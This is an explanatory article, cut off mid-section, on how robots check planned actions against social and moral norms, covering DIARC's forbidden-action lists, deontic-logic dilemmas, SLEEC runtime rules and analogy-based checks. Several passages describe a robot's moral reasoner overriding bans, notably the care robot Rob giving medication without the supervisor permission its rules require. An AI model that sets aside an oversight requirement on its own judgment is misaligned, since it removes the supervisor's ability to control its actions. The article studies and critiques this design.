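# Robots that check their own actions against social and moral norms, from household robots to self-driving cars

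## What it means for a robot to check its own conduct

A propriety check tests, before or during a robot's action, whether the action would break a social or moral norm. It is part of action selection, the process by which a robot decides what to do next. It is meant to catch actions that would finish the task and injure no one, but that people would still object to. Much of the work on these checks comes from Tufts University, where Matthias Scheutz and his colleagues build robots that take spoken instructions, and from Brown University, where the psychologist Bertram Malle studies how people judge one another's behaviour.

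*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) opens with an example from a restaurant kitchen, where assistants pass knives to the chef. A good assistant turns the handle towards the chef and doesn't approach silently from behind holding the blade. Approaching that way is wrong even if the knife touches nobody. The chef will probably reprimand the assistant, who then has to apologise or explain why breaking the rule was justified. The rule is tacit, and the staff can hand each other sharp objects safely because they can all count on it.

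### From a request to a movement

In the same authors' next example, someone in a home kitchen asks a robot, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" Language software turns the sentence into a goal, a state of the world that the robot should bring about. Here, the goal is that the person has something that cuts tomatoes. A component called the Goal Manager then assembles an action script, an ordered list of actions that achieves the goal. In this case, the script is to find an object, pick it up and bring it to the person. Each of these actions breaks down into smaller ones. "Bring" becomes "move to where the person is" and "hand the object over", and the handover is divided further until the robot reaches primitive actions such as grasping, which one of its parts can perform directly as a motion.

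To find a suitable object, the robot needs to know about affordances, the actions an object makes possible for an agent in a given context, such as cutting or threatening with a knife. One rule in the example states, with a confidence of 0.8, that an object with a sharp edge affords cutting in a kitchen. In the example, the robot's vision system detects a sharp edge with 0.95 confidence, and the robot is certain that it is in a kitchen (1.0). Multiplying the three numbers (0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8) gives 0.76, the minimum confidence the robot should have that it can cut with this knife. Rules of the same form govern the grip. The robot should hold the knife by the blade, so that the handle points to the person, but it may hold the handle if the blade is dirty.

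A robot could get all of this right and still walk up behind the person unannounced, carrying a knife. Sarathy and colleagues therefore place a check before each action in the script. The robot compares the scene with situations in its memory, and if the closest match is objectionable, it changes the script. In this case, it alerts the person before moving towards her. Checking before every action, rather than only at the start, is useful because the person may turn her back while the robot is still fetching the knife.

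The proposal builds on DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), the Tufts group's robot architecture, which sets out a robot's software components and how they exchange information. According to *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC*, the group introduced it for a 2005 robot competition, with a robot waiter in mind. *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, by Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, describes it as more a template than a finished program. Builders choose components for vision, language, reasoning or movement, which run in parallel and send one another messages as logical expressions. Every action in the library has conditions that must hold before, during and after it, and the software cancels the action if a condition fails. It also refuses any action that a norm forbids.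 The most important feature for a propriety check is that the script consists of named steps, so another component can read the next step before the robot moves.

Checks before action are also common outside DIARC. Most architectures for norm-following software agents prevent actions that violate norms, according to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024). The NoA architecture filters out individual actions. NBDI filters earlier, among the agent's desires, so an aim that conflicts with a norm never becomes a plan. Both filters can only remove options, whereas the kitchen robot keeps its goal and repairs its plan, which is more useful when the person still wants to cut a tomato.

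Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a command in ordinary language directly into movements, without a script that people can read. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover readable steps from one such model, OpenVLA. They ran it in simulation on ten tasks that each involved placing a bowl on a plate, and recorded the activity in all 33 of its hidden layers. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether, for instance, the gripper held the bowl. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate in most layers, and the team passed their output to DIARC while the task ran.

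That accuracy may overstate how well the method works. The team discarded only states that were true in under 1 per cent or over 99 per cent of frames and did not otherwise balance the data, so a probe for a rare state can score well by nearly always predicting "no". The states are also purely physical, such as a bowl being on a plate or in a drawer, whereas checking propriety would require information about who is standing nearby and which way they are facing. DIARC only monitored the model, and the team left it to future work to have DIARC intervene when something looks wrong.

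### What counts as a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, something in a particular context, provided that enough members of the community in fact follow it (prevalence) and demand that one another follow it (demand). Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because people don't require it of anyone else. The definition doesn't mention punishment, since a community might keep a norm so well that nobody ever has to enforce it.

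A robot that learned only from what people commonly do would confuse habits, such as drinking coffee, with norms, such as queueing. It would also miss most prohibitions, because people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer would notice.

Norms differ in how strongly they demand or prohibit an action, and English terms for this range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required". Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on the order of such terms, and therefore propose writing a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context and 𝔻 takes a value between 0 and 1. Zero means that the action is prohibited, 0.5 that it is optional and 1 that it is prescribed. Prevalence can be represented as a margin of uncertainty around that value. When every available action breaks some norm, a robot can use these values to choose the action that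 breaks the norm with the weakest demand.

Norms also depend heavily on where one is. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions held in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the answers applied to only one scene. They also report prevalence rates of 94 per cent for the most common norm in a scene and 21 per cent for the eighth most common. Those rates seem to measure how many respondents named a norm, not how many people obey it. The dependence on context affects how a check should be designed. Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every possible course of action with every norm the robot knows could quickly become too much to compute. They suggest limiting a robot to a small set of contexts, such as clearing tables in a cafeteria, and first comparing its goals with the short list of things it ought to do there.

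Both social and moral norms fit the definition, and people tell the two apart from an early age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the evidence to the psychologist Elliot Turiel. From the 1970s on, he and his collaborators asked children about moral violations, such as hitting another child, and breaches of social custom, such as wearing pajamas to school. They asked whether each act would still be wrong if the head of the school allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at a different school. By age four, most children thought hitting would be wrong in both cases because it hurts someone, but that whether breaking a school custom was wrong depended on the school's rules.

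Turiel concluded that moral wrongs involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights. Critics, including Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt, replied that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral wrongs. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Southwood also finds the usual ways of separating moral from conventional judgments unsatisfactory. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, he separates them by what the speaker thinks justifies the judgment. A conventional judgment rests on some social practice, while a moral judgment rests on one only indirectly or not at all.

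A working distinction for robots is that a moral norm is based on something like harm or unfairness, while a social norm is based on a shared practice, which can be quite arbitrary. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden rule, contains 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, so that a program cannot pass by recalling familiar customs. The knife case involves both kinds of norm. People object to a silent approach because it frightens them and could injure someone, but the specific word that kitchen staff call out when they pass behind someone is a custom.

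Malle and colleagues' definition does not quite fit this distinction. They hold that a norm exists only where enough people follow it and demand it. But hitting is wrong even where nobody forbids it, as Turiel's four-year-olds recognized. A robot that checks its actions only against its community's norms will not flag cruelty that the community tolerates.

### Propriety, safety, law and efficiency

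Scheutz and Malle observe that robots already work among people with no provision for moral behaviour beyond implicit measures, such as avoiding collisions and following human orders. Collision avoidance is meant to keep people physically safe, but the silent robot with the knife could stop at arm's length, touch no one, and still do something the chef would object to.

Whether an action is lawful also does not settle whether it is proper. In an interview published by Brown University (2014), Malle asked whether a self-driving car should prevent its owner from taking the wheel when the owner is drunk but has to get a child with a seizure to hospital. The law forbids the drive, but the child's need is a reason to allow it. One may well think that the car should refuse because a drunk driver can harm other people, but that reason cannot be found in the traffic code alone.

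Efficiency often conflicts with norms. A draft of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of an ice-cream stand on a warm day. Everyone would rather order on arrival, but everyone waits in line, and the draft treats waiting despite that preference as evidence of a norm. A robot on an errand to the stand would finish sooner by going to the front of the line, and a planner that minimizes only time would send it there.

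Completing a task does not show that a robot has behaved acceptably, either. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026), a paper on detecting and repairing robots' failures, gives the example of a robot that successfully navigates into a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign and so violates the occupant's privacy. *NormAct* (2026), a set of tests for robots in everyday scenes, therefore scores whether a robot achieves its goal separately from whether it follows the norm. The norms tested include waiting in a queue, not interrupting, and approaching a person before starting to talk.

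### The parts of moral competence

A propriety check covers only part of what people expect of a moral agent. Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, list five elements of moral competence. Two are constituents, which the rest draw on:

- moral norms
- a moral vocabulary, the words and concepts for talking about norms and violations

The other three are activities:

- moral judgment, the evaluation of what someone has done
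- moral action, behaviour that conforms to norms
- moral communication, in which an agent expresses judgments of others and explains, justifies or apologises for its own violations

An earlier version of the scheme, in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014), had four components, one of which covered both norms and the language for them.

The check needs norms to test the robot's actions against. It also uses judgment, applied to the robot's own conduct before the act instead of afterwards. Its result feeds into moral action when the robot drops or changes a step. The check doesn't require vocabulary or communication. A robot could avoid every improper approach without being able to explain any of its choices, and this would be a problem only when something went wrong and the chef wanted to know why. The warning in the kitchen is speech, but it is a step in the script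 and doesn't require the robot to discuss norms.

Malle and Scheutz judged the moral competence of robots at the time to be rudimentary at best. They also thought it impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance, so a robot would have to learn many of them where it works.

### From the kitchen to the road

Sarathy and colleagues briefly discuss self-driving cars at the end of their 2016 paper. They write that as these cars learn to navigate safely, they should also meet other drivers' social and moral expectations. For the car, this means "looking at its own driving from others' perspective" and considering whether its actions will have morally positive outcomes.

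Under this remark, a car must do two things: see its driving as others see it, and judge whether those people could accept what they see. The first requires perspective-taking, which means working out what another person can see, believes, fears or wants, including about the car itself. A car could do either one without the other. It might work out that a cyclist behind a parked van cannot see it coming, but drive on at full speed because it has no standard for what it owes the cyclist. Another car may follow a strict rule about how much room to leave a cyclist exactly, and still terrify someone who did not know it was there.

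The wording also leaves unclear whether the car should follow other drivers' expectations or aim for morally positive outcomes. The two often agree, but they can conflict on a road where everyone speeds, because drivers there expect speeding. The wording mentions only drivers, although a car is more dangerous to a pedestrian at a crossing than to another motorist.

All of this is a proposal, which Sarathy and colleagues presented at a workshop on robot architectures. The kitchen episode is a worked example that they did not test on people, and they did not build a car or simulate traffic. They list the amount of computation required and the management of the robot's memories among the problems still to solve. The kitchen robot can run a check in the natural pause between "pick up" and "bring". This is harder in a car because its motion planner, the software that chooses its path and speed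 over the next seconds, has to keep revising that choice while the car is moving.

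## Checking a plan against forbidden actions and states

The simplest propriety check compares each step of an action script with a list of things the robot must not do. In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle described how they had started to build such a check into DIARC. They changed the Action Manager, the component that carries out action scripts, so that it receives a set of impermissible actions when a script starts. The set can vary with the context, so a script for fetching scissors could come with a longer list in a nursery than in an office. Later papers place the check in the Goal Manager.

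The Action Manager then works through the script:

1. It checks whether the next action is in the impermissible set. Because actions break down into smaller ones, it repeats the check at every level, so it can allow "bring" and still catch a forbidden movement inside it.
2. If the action is in the set, it looks for a permitted alternative. It may ask a task planner for a completely new plan.
3. If it finds no alternative, it consults a moral reasoner, provided the robot has one. The reasoner decides whether to override the ban, for instance because leaving the action undone would be morally worse.
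4. If the reasoner recommends an override, the Action Manager performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.

After an override, the action stays in the impermissible set, so the exception applies only to that occasion. The order of the steps makes breaking a norm the last resort. The hardest part is weighing one wrong against another, and Scheutz and Malle say little about how the moral reasoner should do this. A robot without a moral reasoner treats every ban as absolute.

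A plain filter would be easier to build, but it soon fails, as Scheutz explains in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. Suppose a robot has the rule "in situation S, do A", and a designer adds the condition that A must not be on the forbidden list. The robot may now do nothing in S, which can also be wrong. The designer could add inaction to the list and have the robot choose the permitted action it rates highest. That works until every option is on the list. If the robot then falls back on its ordinary ratings, it might leave a badly wounded person waiting for help because carrying them to hospital would use too much energy.

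Scheutz also gives a driving example. A boy runs into the street after his ball, and the car cannot brake in time. It could swerve into a parked car, but someone is sitting inside. Any sensible list would forbid hitting either person, so the car cannot decide which to avoid from the list alone.

### What the robot records

While a script runs, the Action Manager stores a trace of the execution. The trace contains the states the robot passed through, as far as the robot can infer them from the conditions and effects of its actions, and shows where the robot generated alternatives or proposed overrides. Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) use such traces in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*. By their own description, the system they present is a first attempt that detects some norm violations. It consults an ethical reasoner when every action would violate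 a norm, and it keeps track of states that might have violated norms so that the robot can later justify what it did.

Later versions of DIARC keep more information about the robot's actions. *Can you do this?* (2020), a paper on robots that assess their own abilities, says that the Goal Manager stores a whole tree of actions and keeps it after the goal is finished. The tree includes actions the robot performed only to check a condition, such as looking to see whether it was holding an object. People may still reject a justification based on this record, but without it the robot could only guess at its reasons afterwards.

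A trace also includes only the effects written into the action definitions. Scheutz imagines a cat sitting on a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. When the vacuum cleaner starts again, the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. The trace would show that cleaning resumed successfully, but not that the cat was hurt.

### Why forbidden states are harder to check

Many different actions can lead to the same bad result, and listing them all is laborious, so Scheutz and Malle added a set of impermissible states. It is easier to tell a care robot that the patient must not become dehydrated than to list every way of leaving someone without water. Scheutz and Malle also let scripts name a state to achieve instead of the actions that should achieve it.

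A robot can check an action just by looking it up in a finite list, but to check a state, it must also work out whether that state, combined with everything else it knows, implies a forbidden one. Suppose a toddler must never be able to reach a knife, and the robot's next step would leave a knife on the low table. "Knife on the low table" is not on the list of forbidden states, so the robot will detect the problem only if it also considers that a toddler is in the room and can reach the table.

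This reasoning might never end. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the new state implies a forbidden one, but otherwise the robot may keep deriving consequences indefinitely without ever confirming that the state is harmless. Most of the states a household robot deals with are presumably harmless.

A robot could stop searching after half a second, for example, but it would then need a policy for unresolved cases. It would sometimes miss a violation if it went ahead, and abandon many harmless tasks if it refused. In 2014, Scheutz and Malle considered it unclear how best to limit the reasoning. A later version of DIARC seems to have used a more limited check. *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that it avoided actions known to cause a forbidden state directly. Such a check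 always finishes, but it would miss the knife on the low table.

### The patient in pain

Scheutz and Malle's main example is a care robot called Rob that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. Rob must keep her pain as low as possible, but it must also get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain. Rob offers to help her find a more comfortable position, but she asks for pain medication. Rob knows that the medication is appropriate and would have no side effects, but the wireless connection is down and it cannot reach the supervisor. It can either give the medication without permission or leave her in pain.

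The authors write this down in deontic logic, which extends ordinary logic with an operator O, meaning "it is obligatory that". They also use ◇ for "it is physically possible that". With shorter names than theirs, the case looks like this:

1. ¬permission → O¬give (without permission, Rob must not give the medication)
2. pain → O give (if the patient is in pain, Rob must give it)
3. ¬permission (a fact)
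4. pain (an observation)
5. O¬give (from 1 and 3)
6. O give (from 2 and 4)
7. ¬◇(give ∧ ¬give) (Rob cannot both give it and not give it)

Rob cannot meet the obligations in both lines 5 and 6, but the two lines are logically consistent. A contradiction follows only if we add a further principle, such as Kant's "ought implies can", written OA → ◇A. Lines 5 and 6 together imply that Rob ought to give the medication and not give it. By Kant's principle, it must then be possible to do both, which contradicts line 7. At least one of the obligations must therefore be dropped.

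Scheutz and Malle suggest that Rob could apply the same principle to his duty to obtain permission. Because he cannot obtain it, the duty lapses. They then let him drop the ban in line 1 as well and record his reasoning so that he can justify himself to the supervisor.

The last step does not follow. Line 1 forbids Rob to give medication without permission but doesn't require him to get permission, so he can easily obey it by doing nothing. "Ought implies can" cancels only duties that an agent can't fulfil. Being unable to reach the doctor doesn't entitle a pharmacist to hand out the drug. Rob needs another reason to set the ban aside. One such reason would be that the rule exists to protect patients from unsuitable medicine and he knows this medicine is suitable, but the rule's purpose doesn't appear in any of the seven lines.

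The Action Manager handles this judgement through its override. Giving medication would stay in the impermissible set until Rob had permission. The Action Manager would first look for alternatives, such as moving the patient or calling the supervisor again. If these failed, it would use the moral reasoner to evaluate whether leaving her in pain was worse than breaking the rule. If the reasoner rated leaving her in pain as worse, Rob would give the medication, and the trace would show the failed calls. The ban would still apply to the next dose. Otherwise, the script would fail and the patient would stay in pain, so a failed script is not always a safe outcome.

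Scheutz and Malle think that such conflicts are common. An order to do something, or not to do it, creates a dilemma for the robot whenever both acting and not acting would harm somebody. But if even slight harms count, a household robot will face dilemmas all day. For example, turning on a noisy dishwasher may annoy one person, while leaving it off annoys another. A usable system would need some threshold of harm below which it carries out the task anyway.

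### From self-monitoring to norms that depend on place

Researchers in DREAM, a European project on robot-enhanced therapy for autistic children, concluded that robots could not yet do this kind of reasoning. They were supposed to deliver a sub-system that would monitor the robot's decisions and prevent it from distressing or harming anyone. DREAM's *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system* (2019) is instead a white paper on what such a system would need.

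One of the white paper's examples is exposure therapy, in which a therapist gradually confronts a patient with what they fear. A robot with "the patient is distressed" on its list of forbidden states would refuse to give the treatment. To act well, it would have to understand the patient's emotional state and how the therapy should help in the long run. The white paper found gaps in the perception, reasoning and action technology of 2019. For instance, emotion recognition still relied on recordings of people acting out emotions, and speech recognition worked poorly for young children.

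DREAM's robots therefore worked under a therapist, who could override any action before the robot carried it out. Unlike the moral reasoner's override, the therapist's stops actions that the robot's own check has allowed, so it can catch a violation that no list includes, as long as the therapist is paying attention.

The white paper also considers commands that are both vague and wrong. A robot told to drive over a pedestrian should refuse rather than ask which pedestrian. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes experiments in which people watched a robot ask for clarification of a morally problematic command. Afterward, they believed more strongly that the robot would consider the act permissible, and they judged the act itself more permissible. A robot should therefore check whether a command is acceptable before its language software tries to clear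 up an ambiguity.

DREAM suggested a more modest goal, in which designers would identify the relevant situations in advance and program acceptable behaviour for each, without the robot understanding why it was acceptable. Jackson and colleagues, at the Colorado School of Mines, did something similar for places. Scheutz and Malle's design allowed for a different list of prohibitions in each context, but according to Jackson and colleagues, the existing DIARC system forbade an action either everywhere or nowhere, and the robot had no practical way to sense which context it was in.

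Their robot recognizes places with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and passes the name of the place to a task planner. They write a norm as C ⟹ op(x), where C is a context, x is a set of actions or states, and op is "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated". The planner turns a prohibition into the constraint ∀k ¬(Cₖ ∧ xₖ), which means that the context and the forbidden actions or states may not occur together at any step k of the plan. If the plan's length and the list of objects and facts are fixed, the result is a finite logical formula that a standard solver can check. The planner thus avoids the endless reasoning that worried Scheutz and Malle, but it can only use facts on its list.

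In the test, a person asked the robot to report who was in a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. In each room, the robot had to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. The planner produced these three steps for every room except the washroom, where a norm banned taking pictures. For the washroom, it returned the smallest set of conflicting requirements, which showed that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. A robot that checked only its next step would have made the noise before discovering the conflict.

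The planner's output could also help the robot explain a refusal. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, related work on DIARC by Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, describes robots that also consider whether the speaker is authorized to give an instruction, and explain why when they reject it.

The test was small. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Jackson and colleagues played back lidar data they had collected earlier, and the robot made plans without carrying them out. Their washroom norm also seems to forbid more than they intended. It rules out any state in which the robot has taken a picture and is in the washroom, so, read literally, it forbids taking a picture in the corridor and going into the washroom later.

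Their planner has no override either, since it only returns plans that obey the norms. Given Rob's two obligations, it would find no plan and report that the obligations conflict. That report would be useful to a supervisor, if one could be reached, but the patient would still be in pain.

### Rules with exceptions

A newer system has designers write the exceptions into the rules themselves. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, call it SLEEC@run.time, after rules that cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. It has nine rules, and the one for training sessions runs roughly as follows:

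- IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after one minute
- UNLESS the patient has done too few repetitions, IN WHICH CASE encourage them
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged them, IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how they want to continue
- UNLESS the exercises have caused a physical problem, IN WHICH CASE suspend the session and alert a nurse

Another rule resembles Rob's dilemma. If the patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, however, the robot gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. Rob would need a moral reasoner to work out such an exception on the spot, but this robot only has to detect low glucose because its designers did the moral reasoning beforehand.

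The rules run in a separate layer of software around the robot. One component turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". A second uses the rules to work out what the robot must do, and a third translates this into tasks, which take precedence over whatever the robot had planned. The system reacts to conditions as they arise, whereas the Action Manager inspects the next step of a script. To make a robot announce itself before approaching with a knife, the system would have to monitor the condition "about to approach someone from behind".

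De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected response every time. The robot received its instructions an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a condition changed, and within 93 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. A patient in a gym would not notice this delay, but it would matter more in a car, which travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds at 50 kilometres per hour.

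The time needed to evaluate the rules grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. In tests on artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation took less than 300 milliseconds for about half of the sizes tested. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the 39-rule set other researchers had written for a self-driving car. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle for rule sets of the size people have written so far.

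The team derived the expected responses from the same rules that the software was running, so the perfect score shows only that the robot follows its rules. The tests cannot detect a bad rule, and the training rule has a serious weakness. The software goes through the exceptions in order and stops at the first one that does not apply. If a patient finishes every repetition but pulls a muscle, the first exception does not apply, so the software never checks the one about physical problems, and the robot shows the next exercise a minute later.

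De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would try encouragement before it called a nurse, and they say that the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems. But the mealtime rule has the same structure. Under it, the robot alerts a nurse to a risk of low blood sugar only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake, at risk and not ready to eat gets only a reminder.

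The team asked four outside academics, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, for their opinions on the rules, but interviewed no patients or nurses. The 750 tests used simulated sensor readings, so they do not show whether the robot would recognize the conditions correctly. The team also demonstrated the training rule on a real humanoid robot, though that prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute rest.

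### Norms that nobody listed

One objection to all these systems is that nobody can list every norm and exception in advance. Scheutz considers it practically impossible to imagine everything that people will do with a robot in every context. One of his examples is a warehouse robot that stops abruptly as a precaution when a worker comes close. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and gets hurt.

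Lists of prohibitions also tend to miss things that a robot ought to do. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five designs for agents that a user sends to rescue a particular victim. Under the paper's standards, an agent should carry out its assignment and respect prohibitions, such as a ban on entering hazardous areas. It should also take opportunities to rescue others and, where it can, keep the commitments it has already accepted. An agent that passed a second victim without stopping might not break any prohibition.

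The usual reply is that the rules can be incomplete at the start because people can change them later. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues argued in 2013 that designers cannot program compliance in advance when they do not know which norms will apply, so agents need a general mechanism for adapting to the norms they are given. In SLEEC@run.time, for example, an expert can add or remove a rule and upload the new set while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software. In Jackson and colleagues' system, operators specify the norms beforehand, but the planner can also accept new ones from other parts of DIARC.

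In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), the corrections come from a "Moral Advisor", which can be a human overseer, a committee of experts or another normative system. The advisor comments on particular cases and gives reasons, which the system uses to update its moral reasoning. A separate part of the software pursues the robot's goals within the limits that this reasoning sets.

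This is a good reply to the complaint that rules are rigid, and it suits norms that vary from one household or hospital to another. It works less well for norms that nobody has thought of. SLEEC@run.time assumes that its rule set is complete, so it treats a robot as behaving ethically when no rule is triggered. The software cannot distinguish a robot that is behaving well from one that is doing something terrible that no rule covers, so someone else has to notice the behavior, usually after it has happened.

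Even after someone notices, a new rule can only refer to conditions the robot can detect. A robot can't follow "do not wake a patient in REM sleep" unless the patient is wearing a device that tracks sleep. Each new exception can also interfere with the old ones, as the training rule shows, so somebody has to retest the whole set. Robots that could learn missing norms for themselves would help, but in 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that there was no solid model of how even humans represent, activate and learn norms. Until a rule exists, a robot needs another way to judge an unfamiliar situation, such as comparing it with situations it already knows.

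## Judging a plan by its likeness to known situations

A robot that has no rule for a situation can still compare it with situations it knows. Sarathy and colleagues proposed this method for the kitchen robot that fetches a knife. The robot remembers situations and whether the behaviour in each was acceptable, and it judges its next step by the remembered situation most similar to the current one. The memories can come from the robot's own experience, from instruction or from watching people. Nobody has to state the norm that makes a silent approach wrong, as a designer must when listing forbidden actions.

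### What the robot infers about the knife

Affordance rules supply part of the scene description that the comparison needs. Each rule has the form f ∧ c ⟹ a, where f is a feature the robot perceives, c is the context and a is the affordance. The robot used the rule about sharp edges in a kitchen to infer, with a confidence of at least 0.76, that it could cut with the knife.

The robot records this result as an interval, [0.76, 1]. The notation comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning under uncertainty that keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it. The lower number is the strength of the evidence for the claim, and the upper number is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Here, the evidence that the robot can cut with the knife has a strength of 0.76, there is no evidence against it, and the remaining 0.24 is undecided.

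An ordinary probability of 0.76 is different because it assigns the other 0.24 to the knife not cutting. As an interval, that would be [0.76, 0.76]. Intervals also distinguish a robot that knows nothing about an object, which has [0, 1], from one with evenly balanced evidence, which has [0.5, 0.5].

A knife can be used to threaten as well as to cut, and the propriety check depends on its use as a threat. Sarathy and colleagues describe the objects in the robot's memories as having or lacking the affordances of a weapon. But they write out only the rule for cutting, so it is unclear how the robot would work out that it is holding a potential weapon. They also don't explain what happens to the uncertainty when the robot uses an affordance in the comparison.

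### The closest case decides

Before each action, the robot runs the following check:

1. It describes the current scenario, including the script it is about to carry out and the agents and objects involved.
2. It compares this description with the situations in its memory and retrieves up to three of the most similar.
3. If the closest one is acceptable, it carries out the script.
4. Otherwise it modifies the script and checks the new version in the same way.
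5. If it runs out of modifications, it reports an error.

In the example, the robot has never seen anyone approach a person with a knife in a kitchen. It can only compare its plan, to bring the knife without speaking, with three other situations. Each situation has a score that measures how well it matches the plan.

| Stored case | Could the object be a weapon? | Warning? | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
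| Someone comes up from behind with a baseball bat | Yes | No | Strikes the other person | 0.4465 |
| Someone surprises another person from behind with flowers | No | No | Cheers them up | 0.4285 |
| Someone passes behind others with a hot saucepan | Yes | Yes | Nobody is harmed | 0.2910 |

The closest case is the bat case, which is unacceptable, so the robot changes its script to alert the person before moving towards her. When it checks the new script, the closest case is the saucepan case, which is acceptable, so the robot goes ahead. Sarathy and colleagues give no scores for this second round.

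The check is about how the robot's approach would look to the person, which is why it can compare a helpful robot with an attacker. The robot has no intention of hitting anyone, but she can't read the script to know that. If she turns round and finds a machine right behind her with a blade, she has some reason to think of an attack.

### How structure mapping measures likeness

The robot compares situations using the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program from 1986. SME implements the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy from *Structure-Mapping* (1983). According to the theory, people understand an analogy by finding the same pattern of relations in two situations, even when the things in them have little in common.

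Gentner and Forbus (2025) explain this with two events: Fido chased Fluffy, and Fluffy chased Squeaky. Both contain the relation "chased", so the program pairs the chasers, Fido and Fluffy, and the chased, Fluffy and Squeaky. It cannot pair Fluffy with Fluffy, because each item gets only one partner and partners must play the same role. If Fluffy hid because Fido gave chase, the program can carry this over to the other event and suggest that Squeaky hid too. Gentner and Forbus call this a candidate inference, because it may turn out to be false.

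The robot in the kitchen corresponds to the attacker, the person to the victim and the knife to the bat, because in both situations one agent approaches another from behind while holding something dangerous.

SME builds such a match in three stages. It first pairs up all the statements in the two descriptions that use the same relation or attribute, even if the pairs contradict one another. It then groups consistent pairs into clusters and scores each cluster. Finally, it takes the best cluster and adds any others that fit with it.

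The current version of the structure-mapping program matches attributes, such as an object being made of steel, as well as relations, according to *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017). Relations still tend to influence the match more because the score favours large, connected structures, especially those held together by a causal link. People sometimes summarize structure mapping as matching relations and ignoring surface features, which described one mode of the original program.

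### A narrow margin

The bat case scored 0.018 higher than the flowers case, a difference of about 4 per cent of the bat case's score. If the flowers case had scored higher, the closest match would have been a pleasant surprise, and the robot would have walked up silently with the knife. Sarathy and colleagues say that the scores do not lie on any particular scale, so it is hard to tell from the number alone how large the difference is.

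We can estimate this roughly from the default settings of a later version of SME, in which each matching pair starts with a score of 0.0005 and passes eight times its score down to the items inside it (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, *Supplemental Material*). Suppose we add a relation such as "is taller than" to both descriptions, between two agents who already correspond. The relation contributes 0.0005 and each agent gains 0.004, for a total of 0.0085. Three such details would therefore close the gap. A causal link between two relations that already match would add more than 0.13, because the extra score passes down through two levels.

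This calculation assumes that the kitchen scores are raw totals. Sarathy and colleagues do not report their settings, and SME can also divide its scores by the size of the description. Whatever the settings, the ranking depends on how someone chose to describe the scenes. If an engineer records that the flower-giver made the other person jump, and that the robot might do the same, the flowers case matches the plan more closely, even though nothing in the kitchen has changed.

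When researchers write descriptions by hand, they may choose the details that produce the result they want, often without knowing it. Forbus and colleagues call this problem tailorability and recommend taking descriptions from an independent source, such as a program that reads text or interprets drawings. Sarathy and colleagues do not publish the descriptions behind their three scores, so nobody else can check how much the scores depend on the wording.

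The features in the table suggest that the first verdict is less secure than the second. The silent plan involves a possible weapon, no warning and no harm. It shares two of these three features with each stored case: the weapon and silence with the bat, the silence and harmlessness with the flowers, and the weapon and harmlessness with the saucepan. SME does not simply count features, but a count would give a three-way tie. Once the robot adds a warning, the plan shares all three features with the saucepan case and only one with each of the others.

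A more cautious robot could object whenever any retrieved case was unacceptable. But with only three memories, it might retrieve the bat case every time and reject every script, including the one with the warning. It would do better to accept a script only if the script was clearly more similar to the closest acceptable case than to the closest unacceptable one. Without the scores from the second round, we can't tell whether the script with the warning would pass this test.

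It is also unknown whether people would rank the cases as SME did. Researchers could find out fairly easily by describing the silent approach to people and asking which of the three situations it most resembles.

### Finding the right change

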